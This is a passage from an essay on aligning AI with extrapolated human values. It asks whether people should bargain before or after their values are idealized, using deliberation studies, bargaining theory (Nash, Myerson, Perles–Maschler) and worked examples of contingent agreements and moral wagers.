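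*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. People's own views also moved, which is more interesting for idealization. Groups were less divided after the AI-mediated discussion. Tessler and colleagues also found that simply sharing opinions with one another did not reduce division. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), adds that participants approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, even after controlling for the extra time and effort they had put in.

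But the Habermas Machine is designed to find agreement, so it isn't a neutral test of whether there was agreement to find. The follow-up essay notes that the machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revisions gave minorities more than their share. The common ground it found therefore depended partly on how it weighted people's opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also discusses a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation should respect. Volpe points out that Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, didn't think deliberation should be structured to aim at consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, which has people vote on statements and groups the voters by their answers, so it maps the disagreement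 instead of reducing it to one text.

People who distrust AI may also stay out of such discussions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans about the usefulness of AI in six deliberative tasks. Respondents, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. They didn't evaluate actual AI statements, and might have responded more favourably if they had, but a consensus among volunteers could easily leave out the people who object to the method.

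### How far the evidence reaches

These studies cover short distances in Yudkowsky's sense. After a few hours or a weekend, participants are still much the same people and can recognize their new opinions as their own. An idealized self may have reflected for decades longer, and the studies provide little evidence about whether the early changes would continue, level off or reverse.

Most of the questions were also about policy, and opinions about policy mix facts with values. A Texan who switched from conservation to coal may have cared about nature as much as before but learned something about the electricity supply. Three Texas surveys came closest to measuring values, by asking people to rank broad goals such as low cost, environmental quality and a secure supply. Agreement on the most important goal rose slightly in one survey and fell slightly in the other two, while $S$ rose in all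 three. This is weak evidence that the pattern extends beyond choices between power plants. But ranking goals for an electric company is very different from deciding what the universe should be like, so Armstrong's prediction about far-mode ideals remains largely untested.

Longer experiments are hard to run because participants have to keep reading, writing and coming back. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would remove much of that burden. But the representatives would have to predict accurately how people would change their minds in order to show where their values end up after long reflection. We would also need an independent way to check those predictions.

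The studies give reason to doubt that information and civil discussion reliably produce agreement, or that reflection always drives people apart. It seems more likely that idealized people would agree on some things and disagree more clearly on others, and that the mix would depend on who they had talked to and how.

### What convergence and divergence imply for each order

If idealization makes people's values converge strongly, that favors idealizing first, because the idealized selves would have little left to bargain over and CEV's coherence test would be easier to pass. If present people bargained first, they would make concessions to settle disputes that were going to disappear anyway. A fixed deal might then hold them to a compromise that neither side still wanted. A contingent agreement could avoid this by releasing everyone if their idealized selves turn out to agree.

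If reflection makes people's values diverge instead, the coherence test leaves less to act on. Bargaining first would preserve some of today's overlap, as Armstrong hoped, although part of that overlap may come from shared factual mistakes. It would also leave the idealized selves with terms they might find alien. Whether the overlap survives depends on how much of the deal can be rewritten during idealization.

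Divergence is different from conflict, though. Two people with identical tastes will fight if both want to rule the same country. If one comes to care only about forests on Earth and the other only about building things in distant galaxies, their values have diverged widely, but each can have nearly everything they want. Armstrong's worry about one person's paradise being another's hell applies to ideals that dictate how everyone else must live. So divergence is a bigger problem for a test based on shared wishes than for a bargain that can give different people different things. The Deliberative Polls support the same conclusion. If reflection leaves people with more varied favorites but a common view of the trade-offs, idealized selves could use that common view to bargain, while little might pass CEV's original test.

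A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a scheme that doesn't require guessing whether reflection will make people's values converge. The AI would act for a group only on wishes that its members share now and would still share after extrapolation. The commenter worried that nobody would be able to tell if the AI extrapolated wrongly, and wanted people's present wishes to serve as a check. If values converge, the AI couldn't act on agreements that only reflection would produce, and if they diverge, it couldn't act on present agreements that reflection would dissolve.

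## When the order changes the result

Suppose two people, A and B, don't know what they would want after full reflection, but they can list the possibilities and agree on how likely each one is. They could idealize first and bargain once they know what they want, or they could sign a contingent agreement now. In cases this simple, we can calculate what each of them gets either way.

### Reflection as news

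Economists have studied how a group's choices change when it makes them before an uncertainty is resolved (ex ante) instead of afterwards (ex post). Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that even the Pareto principle, which says society should respect unanimous preferences, has an ex ante and an ex post version. Adam and Annie, for instance, are unanimous about their deal only ex ante.

We can apply this work to extrapolation by treating the result of idealization as something people will learn later, like tomorrow's weather. Until they learn it, each person judges a contingent agreement by its expected value.

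The analogy is imperfect because the result of idealization depends on the procedure, whereas the weather doesn't depend on who forecasts it. If several procedures are equally reasonable, there may be no hidden fact to discover. Fred the hunter-gatherer couldn't list the possible findings about himself, let alone assign them probabilities. People also keep the same values when they hear a weather forecast. Someone who hears what their idealized self wants may not care, and would then have little reason to judge a deal by that self's preferences.

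It also isn't obvious what would make a gain to one possible idealized self bigger than a gain to another, because the two have separate preferences. A person who is unsure about the weather, by contrast, has one set of preferences covering both rain and sunshine, so they can say whether they would rather have an umbrella in the rain or sunglasses in the sun. We will assume for now that gains to different idealized selves can be compared. We will also assume that there are two equally likely findings, and that A and B each get 0 if they fail to agree.

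### Example 1: both gain by agreeing early

A and B have to decide how to manage some land, which they can divide in any proportion. Under the first finding, A turns out to care a lot about the land and B only a little, so controlling all of it is worth 9 to A and 1 to B. Under the second finding, it is worth 1 to A and 9 to B.

Suppose they wait and then use Nash's rule. When A's share is $x$, the product of their gains under the first finding is $9x(1-x)$, which peaks at $x = 1/2$, so A gets 4.5 and B gets 0.5. The second finding also leads to an equal split, which is worth 0.5 to A and 4.5 to B. Before the finding, each can therefore expect $(4.5 + 0.5)/2 = 2.5$.

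If they bargain early, they choose A's share under the first finding, $x$, and under the second, $y$, at the same time. Their expected gains are

$$a = \tfrac12(9x + y), \qquad b = \tfrac12\big((1-x) + 9(1-y)\big).$$

With $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, whoever has more at stake gets all the land, and each person expects 4.5. Nash's rule selects this agreement. A could gain more only by taking land under the second finding, where B would lose 9 for every 1 that A gained, which would lower the product. The same is true of B under the first finding.

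A and B gain from agreeing before the finding only if the terms depend on it. If they agreed today to split the land equally whatever the finding, they would again expect only 2.5 each. After the finding, they can no longer make a deal that depends on it, because the person who cares more has nothing to offer in return.

Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change a Nash bargain, so the fact that one person cares nine times as much as the other doesn't affect the result of late bargaining. Some other rules do depend on comparing utilities between people. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff. Under a rule that equalizes the two sides' gains, doubling the Union's payoffs moves the tariff from halfway along its range to two thirds of the way.

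### Example 2: one gains and the other loses

Now suppose that under the first finding A and B want compatible things, and each can have everything they care about, worth 1 to each. Under the second finding they disagree over a divisible decision that is worth 4 to A and 1 to B. If A gains $a$ and B gains $b$, the best combinations available to them form the line

$$\frac{a}{4} + b = 1.$$

With late bargaining, A and B each gain 1 under the first finding. Under the second, they maximize $a(1 - a/4)$, which gives $a = 2$ and $b = 1/2$. A's expected gain is 1.5 and B's is 0.75.

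An early agreement would also give both of them 1 under the first finding, since neither gains from the other having less. They only have to settle how much A gets under the second finding, say $t$. Then $a = \tfrac12(1 + t)$ and $b = \tfrac12(2 - t/4)$, and eliminating $t$ gives

$$b = \frac98 - \frac a4, \qquad \tfrac12 \le a \le \tfrac52.$$

The product $a(9/8 - a/4)$ peaks at $a = 9/4$, where $b = 9/16$, so A now expects 2.25 and B expects 0.5625. Under the second finding, A gets 3.5 out of a possible 4, while B gets 0.125.

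B loses a quarter of their expected gain by agreeing early. Nash's rule stops where a small transfer would raise one person's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. At the late result, taking 0.01 from B lowers B's gain by about 1.3% and raises A's by 0.04, or about 2.7%, so the early bargain continues to move gains from B to A. B's loss is small in percentage terms because B can already count on doing well under the first finding. B therefore gives up expected gain because their values might turn out to be easy to satisfy.

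In the land example, both people could do better than the late result. Here the late result lies on the early frontier, since $9/8 - 1.5/4 = 0.75$, so changing the order can only help one person at the other's expense. A would want the AI's designers to bargain first and B would want them to idealize first, even if A and B agreed on every fact and probability.

### Maximizing the total

If the parties maximize the sum of their gains instead of the product, both examples give the same result in either order. In Example 1, giving the land to whoever has more at stake always produces the larger total, so each person expects 4.5 whether they choose early or late. In Example 2, the late rule gives them 1 each under the first finding, then 4 to A and nothing to B under the second, so their expected gains are 2.5 and 0.5. The early rule maximizes $a + 9/8 - a/4$, which rises until it reaches the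 same gains, $a = 2.5$ and $b = 0.5$.

This works for any weighted sum, as long as the weights are the same under every finding. If $w_i$ is person $i$'s weight, then

$$\max_c \sum_i w_i \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(c(s), s) = \sum_s p(s) \max_{c(s)} \sum_i w_i\, u_i(c(s), s).$$

When a bargaining rule maximizes a sum, the best overall agreement combines the best choice under each finding, because the choice under one finding doesn't restrict the choice under the other. Nash's early bargain maximizes a product, so the choices can't be made separately. B's gain under one finding changes how much weight the bargain puts on B's gain under the other.

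Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that essentially no other kind of rule has this property. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of gains available under the two findings, and let $f$ be a rule that picks a point from any such set. The expected gains available to people who bargain early form the set $\tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 T$, which contains every halfway point between a member of $S$ and a member of $T$. The order makes no difference if

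$$f(\tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 T) = \tfrac12 f(S) + \tfrac12 f(T).$$

Myerson requires the same for all other probabilities and calls this condition linearity. His first theorem shows that if a linear rule never picks an outcome when another would make everyone better off, it must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum of people's gains.

Suppose that at the point the rule picks under the first finding, A could give up 1 to let B gain 3, and at the point it picks under the second, B could give up 2 to let A gain 2. A plan that made both changes would leave both people better off than the average of the two picks, so an early bargain that wastes nothing can't match that average. The two orders can agree in general only if A and B can trade gains at the same rate at every point the rule picks. A weighted sum meets this condition because its weights fix the rate. In Example 1, Nash's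 late bargains stop at points with very different rates, 9 to 1 in one case and 1 to 9 in the other.

The order can still matter under a utilitarian rule if the rule breaks ties inconsistently. If a unit of land is worth 1 to each person, for example, every division gives the same total, so the rule could favor A in early bargains and B in late ones. In *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) completed Myerson's result for two people by showing that the linear rules are exactly the utilitarian rules with "egalitarian tie-breaking."

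A rule can be unfair even if the order doesn't change its result. Maximizing the total gives B less in Example 2 than either Nash bargain does, and under it a person whose idealized self cares mildly about everything would rarely get their way.

### Rules that cause no dispute about timing

One could ask for less than linearity. Perhaps the order may change the result, provided that nobody ever does worse by agreeing early. Myerson's second theorem concerns rules of this kind, which satisfy

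$$f(\tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 T) \ge \tfrac12 f(S) + \tfrac12 f(T)$$

for every person, and likewise for other probabilities. He calls this condition concavity. If a concave rule wastes nothing and also meets Nash's condition about deleting options that nobody would have chosen, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, quotes Myerson's remark that under concave rules "timing would never be a cause for dispute", because everyone would agree that planning ahead gives better results.

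Equalizing gains removes the dispute in both examples. In Example 1, the late egalitarian bargain gives a tenth of the land to whoever cares more, so each person gets 0.9. The early bargain gives each an expected 4.5, so both prefer it. In Example 2, each person expects 0.9 in either order.

But this is equality of expectations, not outcomes. After the early bargain in Example 1, one person has 9 and the other has nothing. Myerson gives a similar case in which two people would rather toss a coin for 10 units than receive 4 each for certain. Prettenthaler doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result of the toss equitable.

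He develops the point with a two-person society that faces a 5% risk of disaster. Under one plan, A has 500 and B has 1,000 if there is no disaster, and A has 1,000 and B has 400 if there is one. A's expectation is 525 and B's is 970. The society could add a relief program that leaves both with 500 after a disaster, but this would lower A's expectation to 500. Under a rule that favors the person with the lower expectation, the society therefore rejects relief in advance. After a disaster, B is worse off, so the same rule supports relief.

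The society could avoid reversing itself by averaging what the worst-off person would have in each case. The average is 495 without relief and 500 with it, so the society would plan for relief and stick to the plan. But that would change the standard of equality it started with. Prettenthaler therefore distinguishes consistency over time from the stronger property of reaching the same answer whether one judges before or after. A scheme could be consistent over time and still depend on whether the designers apply its rule to expectations or to results.

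### The Perles–Maschler rule

Unlike Nash's rule, egalitarian and utilitarian rules need a common unit for different people's gains. Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, found a rule for two people that also needs no common unit, but under which both always prefer to agree immediately. Calvo and Gutiérrez (1994), in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games*, explain that the rule's main condition, super-additivity, prevents one person from wanting to settle while the other wants to wait. Applied to two possible findings, super-additivity amounts to the same inequality as Myerson's concavity. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, cites a 2017 proof by Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar that the two conditions are equivalent for rules that waste nothing.

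The Perles–Maschler solution can be found by moving two points toward each other along the frontier, one starting where A has as much as possible and the other where B does. A makes concessions as the first point moves, and B does as the second moves. At each moment, the rate at which one person loses times the rate at which the other gains must be the same for both points. The solution is where the points meet.

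On a straight frontier that slopes from one axis to the other, the two points meet in the middle, so the late bargains in both examples have the same results as under Nash's rule. The early frontier in Example 2 has a flat stretch, a sloping stretch from (0.5, 1) to (2.5, 0.5), and a vertical stretch. The points cross the flat and vertical stretches instantly, since one person can gain there without the other losing anything. They meet halfway along the slope, at (1.5, 0.75), which is what the parties would expect from bargaining late, so B no longer loses by agreeing early.

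| Rule | Example 1, late | Example 1, early | Example 2, late | Example 2, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 0.75 | 2.25, 0.5625 |
| Largest total | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Equal gains | 0.9, 0.9 | 4.5, 4.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Perles–Maschler | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 0.75 | 1.5, 0.75 |

*Expected gains of A and B.*

The rule avoids Myerson's second theorem by giving up the condition about deleted options, as Kıbrıs notes. Removing an outcome that nobody would have chosen can change the shape of the frontier and therefore where the two points meet. That seems a tolerable drawback, given that the rule removes disputes about timing.

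The method fails with three people. Perles (1982) proved in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* that no rule for three people can meet the conditions. So if such a rule wastes nothing, treats people symmetrically and ignores the units of their utilities, there must be some uncertain bargain in which one of them would do better by waiting. Someone else would then do better by settling at once, because otherwise the early result would be wasteful. Any rule of this kind for extrapolating humanity would face disputes like the one in Example 2, although Perles's theorem doesn't show how common or serious they would be.

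Calvo and Gutiérrez extend gradual concessions to larger groups, but they have to give up super-additivity. Pallaschke and Rosenmüller (2007), in *A superadditive solution for cephoidal bargaining problems*, keep super-additivity for a restricted class of feasible sets. We have no particular reason to expect conflicts between idealized people to fall into that class. Thomson remarks that the Perles–Maschler solution hasn't played a role in the recent literature.

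### When the disagreement point is uncertain

Reflection might change how much people would mind failing to agree without changing what they can achieve together. For example, A might turn out to value independence, and so have less to lose if there is no agreement. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, studies bargains in which the parties know what they could agree on but are unsure what happens if they don't.

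Suppose A and B are again dividing 10 units, and A's fallback will be either 0 or 4, with equal probability, while B's is 0. Late Nash bargaining gives A 5 or 7, so A expects 6. If they bargain early, A's expected fallback is 2, and maximizing $(x-2)(10-x)$ also gives A 6. On a straight frontier like this one, the order doesn't change what either party expects to get.

Chun describes a family of "linear solutions" for these problems, including Nash's rule, the egalitarian rule and the Kalai–Rosenthal rule, which picks the point where the frontier meets a line from the disagreement point to the most that each party could possibly get. The order can still change the result under a rule in this family. Suppose the parties use Nash's rule, and the frontier runs straight from (0, 10) to (6, 6), then more steeply to (10, 0). B's fallback is 0, and A's is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If A's fallback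 turns out to be 0, each party gets 6. If it turns out to be 4, A gets 7 and B gets 4.5. By waiting to find out, A expects 6.5 and B expects 5.25. An early bargain based on A's average fallback of 2 gives them 6 each, so this time A would rather wait.

In *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, Bossert and Peters (1999) call the condition that rules out such cases disagreement point concavity. Under a rule that satisfies it, the parties never prefer waiting to settling on the basis of their expected payoffs. Bossert and Peters also consider parties who don't use probabilities and judge an uncertain deal by the smallest gain it might give them. This approach could suit people who can imagine several idealized versions of themselves but have no idea which is likely.

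Bossert and Peters show that the efficient rules for such cautious parties all follow a path from the disagreement point to the frontier, never reducing one person's gain while raising another's. The simplest example is the rule that gives everyone equal gains. If the parties are optimists who judge every deal by its best case, no rule is efficient. So whether a deal looks worth making early also depends on how people handle uncertainty about themselves, which reflection might change.

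### When the order makes no difference

Maximizing a weighted sum makes the order irrelevant only if early and late bargainers have the same options. If the AI has to clear or spare a forest before it finishes extrapolating anyone, the idealized selves will bargain over whatever remains. The choices must also be separable, meaning that resources used under one finding are still available under another. This condition is met automatically when only one finding can come true.

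The order can also change the result when the parties disagree about the probabilities. Suppose control of a decision is worth 1 to A and 2 to B under the first finding, and nothing to either under the second. After the first finding, maximizing the total gain gives control to B. But if A initially thought this finding 90% likely and B thought it only 10% likely, then control was worth 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B beforehand, and applying the same rule at that point gives it to A. Mongin and Pivato describe a related problem, in which theorems often used to defend utilitarianism do not extend well from settings where the probabilities are given to settings where people form their own. People are likely to disagree in this way about what reflection will find, since many of them expect to be proved right.

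A right to refuse an agreement can also make the order matter. In Example 1, suppose whoever cares less about the land could secure 0.5 by refusing. After the finding, that person would insist on half the land, and each would again have an expected 2.5, so before the finding both would expect to gain by giving up the right to refuse.

Even under Nash's rule, the early and late bargains coincide if reflection changes everybody's gains in the same proportion. For example, suppose the land is worth 1 to each person under the first finding and 9 to each under the second. Late bargaining gives each of them 0.5 or 4.5, an average of 2.5. The early frontier is $a + b = 5$, which also gives each person 2.5. So the order needn't matter just because people may learn that a decision is more important than anyone had thought. The order can change the result when reflection changes how much one person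 has at stake relative to another, or how far their aims conflict.

### Comparing one person's possible selves

In Example 1, A has 9 at stake under one finding and 1 under the other. The early bargain depends entirely on comparing these stakes across two versions of A who will never both exist, one who comes to care about the land and one who doesn't.

But utilities have no natural unit. Suppose we multiply the utilities of the less interested A and the less interested B by 9. Each self still prefers the same things, but everyone now has 9 at stake under both findings. A and B expect 4.5 each from splitting the land equally after the finding, and a contingent agreement made beforehand can no longer improve on this.

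If we multiply by 81 instead, A has 9 at stake under the first finding and 81 under the second, while B has 81 under the first and 9 under the second. The early Nash bargain now gives the land to B under the first finding and to A under the second. This reverses the earlier deal, even though all four selves would still make the same choices.

This differs from the familiar problem of comparing one person with another. Nash's rule gives the same result if we multiply all of A's numbers by 10 under both findings, but not if we multiply only the numbers for one of A's possible selves. Late Nash bargaining doesn't require comparing a person's possible selves, because it takes place after the finding, when only one version of each person is left. It would split the land equally in all the cases above. An AI that couldn't make the comparison could therefore carry out the late bargain but couldn't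 work out the terms of the early one, though it wouldn't know whether the late bargain was wasteful.

Pivato, in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that people could manipulate a simple utilitarian rule by rescaling the utilities they report. One response is relative utilitarianism, which rescales utilities and adds them in the same way as *CEV-inspired models*, except that it sets the disagreement outcome, rather than the worst outcome, to 0. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, derived this rule by replacing Nash's condition about deleted options with a weaker form of Myerson's linearity condition. Baris also found that, unlike Nash's rule, it is ex ante efficient when the parties face a lottery over future bargains. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, interprets the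 linearity condition as a kind of dynamic consistency, in which the expected result of a plan must also be the solution to the expected problem.

For idealization, however, it matters when the rescaling happens. If the AI rescales each person's utility once, across all the findings, A and B can each expect at most 5 in Example 1. Their weights are then equal, and the rule gives the land to whoever has more at stake. If the AI rescales again after each finding, control of all the land is always worth 1 to A and 1 to B. Every division then has the same total, and the AI can no longer tell that one of them cares much more. Rescaling after each finding amounts to assuming that reflection never changes how much a person has at stake overall.

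Peitler notes that plain sums make sense when utilities have absolute meaning, for instance when they express willingness to pay. But a common currency may not help, because its value can depend on the finding. In Forethought's example, Annie wants to trade because resources are worth three times as much to her if moral realism is true. If we measured her gains in resources, each unit would count the same whether or not realism is true, so the measure would leave out her reason for trading.

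The most direct way to make the comparison is to ask the present A. If A, not knowing what reflection will show, would give up nine acres under the second finding to gain one under the first, that choice fixes the relative size of the stakes. Ordinary insurance works this way, since people can say how much they would pay in good times for help in bad ones. But if the idealized self is very different from the present A, A would be judging how much weight to give someone they may not understand, using the values and beliefs that idealization is supposed to correct. We could idealize that judgment too, but different idealized versions of A might weigh the stakes differently, and we would need a way to decide between them before A and B could agree on terms.

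## What is gained by agreeing before reflection

When A and B agreed early about the land, they were in effect insuring each other. The main reason to bargain before idealizing anyone is that it lets people make trades like this before they know how reflection will turn out.

### Insurance and early news

Forethought gives an example. Two people face even odds of ending up with 100 units of wealth or 25, and whenever one gets 100 the other gets 25. Both are risk-averse and value $r$ units at $\sqrt r$, so each extra unit matters less than the last. Without a deal, each expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to split the total equally, each is sure of 62.5 units, worth about 7.91.

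Suppose someone announces who will get the 100 before the two have signed. The person who will get it no longer has any reason to share, so both are left with the original gamble. Before the announcement, each would give up as much as 6.25 units to delay it until after they sign, because the remaining 56.25 units are worth 7.5, the same as the gamble.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people who own claims to corn that pay out only in certain weather. Anyone who secretly learns the weather in advance can profit by trading with people who don't know it. But if everyone learns it at the same time, before any trading, the amount of corn stays the same and some people are left with worthless claims. A community of risk-averse people would therefore pay an outsider who knew the weather to keep quiet until they had traded.

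In an idealize-first scheme, the AI finds out what everyone's idealized values are before it lets them bargain, which is what the community would pay the outsider not to do.

That isn't an argument against reflection, though, because in another version of Hirshleifer's model people trade before they hear the news, and then they have no reason to suppress it. News can also be useful, since farmers who know that rain is coming can plant something else. Hirshleifer accepts that this weakens the case for secrecy. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together: public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks. Even free and precise information does harm if sharing risks would have protected them better.

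Idealization would presumably be very useful in the same sense as in the farmers' case, since an AI that learned what people really cared about could stop producing things they didn't care about. A contingent agreement keeps both this benefit and the insurance, because people sign it before the AI learns what they really care about, and the AI acts afterward.

### Dividing power before anyone has won

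Forethought's paper is about deals people might make before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI. The parties may be unsure who will end up with most of the resources, how much those resources will be worth to them, or which moral views are correct. None of the deals requires them to disagree about the odds.

The main example of a deal over shares involves the United States and China. Without a deal, they race until one gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so they value $r$ units at $\log_{10} r$. This makes 10,000 units worth 4 and 1 unit worth 0. If each is equally likely to win, racing is worth 2 to each, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to split the resources equally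 would give each 5,000.

If the chance that the US wins is $p$, the race is worth as much to the US as a guaranteed $10^{4p}$ units, and as much to China as a guaranteed $10^{4(1-p)}$ units. Any deal that gives each country more than its guaranteed amount is better for both than racing.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
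| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The US will accept an even split as long as $10^{4p}$ is no more than 5,000, so $p$ can be at most $\log_{10}(5{,}000)/4$, or about 0.92. By the same calculation, China will accept one as long as $p$ is at least about 0.08. Outside that range, the favorite would rather race than take half. Both would still prefer some uneven deal to racing, but at $p = 0.99$ the US would insist on at least 91% of everything.

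Forethought argues that, whatever the current odds, waiting reduces the amount the two sides can expect to divide. Neither side can expect the odds to shift in its favor, because it would already have taken any such expectation into account. But the amount to divide falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even. The side that is ahead may still be tempted to hold out, and the other side would have to offer it better terms to settle now.

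A short delay loses much less than it appears from the table. Suppose the odds are even today and news will soon move them to 0.9 or 0.1. The surplus from a deal will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, but the two sides can still make a deal that leaves them all 10,000 units between them. If they divide the surplus equally, the leader will get about 6,990 and the other side 3,010. Before the news, that gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 4,587 units, which is 413 fewer than the 5,000 it would get by agreeing now. The loss becomes very large if they wait until one side has won and no longer needs a deal.

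The gain also depends on both sides being risk-averse. If they valued resources in proportion to the amount, an even chance of winning the race would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and neither would accept 5,000. Reflection could change how people feel about risk. Present leaders may mainly want security and prosperity, which don't require 10,000 units. If their idealized selves wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people, they wouldn't see the deal as a gain.

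Forethought also thinks that an outsider should welcome such a deal, because it would leave the world with at least two centers of power that could trade and learn from each other, instead of one that might impose mistaken values on everyone. People who don't know who will be strong may also choose terms that are good for everyone overall, while those who know they are strong can push for terms that favor themselves. The paper compares this to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose social arrangements without knowing their own position in them, but says that real parties would be only partly ignorant. Even complete ignorance about the finding doesn't guarantee equal gains, as B's loss from early Nash bargaining showed.

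### Trading across different futures

Deals over material stakes work even if nobody's relative position is in doubt. Suppose that Bob and a partner will each have 100 units if people can privately own resources in space and 10 units if they can't, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Bob is risk-averse and values $r$ units at $\log_{10} r$, while his partner cares only about the expected amount. Bob promises his partner 30 units if private ownership is possible, in return for 8 if it isn't. Bob then has 70 or 18 units, which is as good to him as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6 without the deal. His partner has 130 or 2, which raises the partner's expected amount from 55 to 66.

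People with the same attitude to risk can also trade if they value resources for different reasons. Someone who wants to reduce wild animal suffering might trade for more resources in futures where each unit reduces that suffering more. Forethought compares this to a philanthropist who buys shares that will do well if AI progresses quickly, because that is when the philanthropist's grants would do the most good.

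In deals over normative stakes, the parties bet on moral questions. Forethought gives an example about a totalist view, on which the best future is the one with the greatest total of what is good. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that this view is right, in which case each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good as it would otherwise. Ben gives it the same chance but values resources equally either way. They start with 50 units each. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the totalist view is right, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is wrong. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good that Ava expects to do almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040.

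Ava can't do much better than double her impact by trading with Ben, because he has only 50 units to sell. In a large market, she could stake everything on the 10% case and get about ten times as many resources in it. But her expected impact could never rise more than tenfold, even if the totalist view made resources a trillion times as valuable. The limit comes from the probability, so someone who thinks they have a small chance of discovering something of overwhelming moral importance can't use this kind of deal to gain overwhelming influence.

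Someone has to decide who has won Adam and Annie's wager on moral realism. A wise mutual friend could do it, but most people would find it hard to agree on a judge. Forethought suggests an AI arbiter. Adam and Annie could choose a future model from a developer they both more or less trust, agree on the exact question and the date, and require the model to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigor. The model would review the state of the debate, reason about the question at length, and declare a winner or cancel the wager. Adam and Annie would also have to negotiate over the model and the wording, since whoever chooses them may influence the verdict.

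The wager pays out on what the arbiter concludes, which may not be the truth. Adam had promised 4 units if realism is true, Annie had promised 6 if it is false, and each unit was worth three times as much to Annie if it is true. Suppose that the arbiter is right with probability $r$, whichever answer is correct. Annie's expected gain is then

$$\tfrac12\big(12r - 18(1-r)\big) + \tfrac12\big(4(1-r) - 6r\big) = 10r - 7,$$

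so she should sign only if she thinks the arbiter is right more than 70% of the time. Adam values units equally either way and expects to gain 1 however unreliable the arbiter is. The people who stake resources on moral convictions therefore have the most to fear from a bad judge.

### Agreeing on a method before seeing its answer

Arbital gives a different reason to agree early. The physicists Millikan and Nannikan could agree on a method while they didn't know its answer, and it would also help if the AI never told them the answer. Arbital argues the same about values. While nobody knows what extrapolation will produce, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow her extrapolated volition over Bob's, so they may as well all agree to extrapolate everyone. Alice, Bob and Carol could then set up commitments or checks to ensure that Dennis and Evelyn,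 who will build the AI later, keep to the plan.

Each physicist, however, is happy to let the AI investigate because he expects it to prove him right, so their agreement isn't a form of insurance. It seems to work because they disagree about the odds, whereas Forethought's deals work between people who agree about them.

Suppose Nannikan finds out early that the AI will settle on Millikan's figure. If he only wanted the AI to have the right figure, the news is a good reason to change his mind, and he can stay in the agreement, but if he wanted to win the argument, he will look for a way out of the agreement.

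Alice might predict that the AI will side with Bob because her own idealized self would come to agree with him. If she trusts the method, she can treat this prediction much as Nannikan would treat a good measurement. But she might predict that she will lose because more people share Bob's values. That gives her no evidence about whether her values are mistaken, and she will stay only if she has no better option. Suppose Alice and Bob each value getting their way at 1, losing at 0, and leaving to start a rival project at 0.3. The agreement then holds only while each thinks they have at least a 30% chance of getting their way.

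Some people can already predict how they will fare, even without knowing what anyone's idealized self wants. A reader commenting on the Arbital page points out that giving everyone equal weight would take a lot of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators. The reader suggests that a scheme meant to avoid conflict would give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect, but this would also preserve many of today's inequalities. So ignorance about the outcome may help people agree on how to extrapolate values, but it helps much less with agreeing on how to weigh those values against each other.

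Arbital notes that people may want to override the result once they see it. The ancient Greeks, for example, would have been horrified if they had built such an AI and found no glorious deaths in battle in its plans. But if they had refused to look, on the principle that they shouldn't interfere, they might have missed a bug that turned the world into paperclips. One suggestion is to let a single volunteer inspect the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Everyone else would have less to quarrel over because they wouldn't know the result, but they would have to rely on one person to notice anything wrong.

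Another suggestion is to let the project's contributors, with their own volitions extrapolated, approve or reject the result for everyone. The procedure would ignore any hope they had of getting something better from the fallback. Otherwise, they could use the vote to bargain for better terms after the veil lifted.

### When the loser wants to withdraw

A contingent agreement nearly always leaves somebody with a reason to break it. If reflection shows that Adam owes Annie something under the agreement, his idealized self would be better off withholding it.

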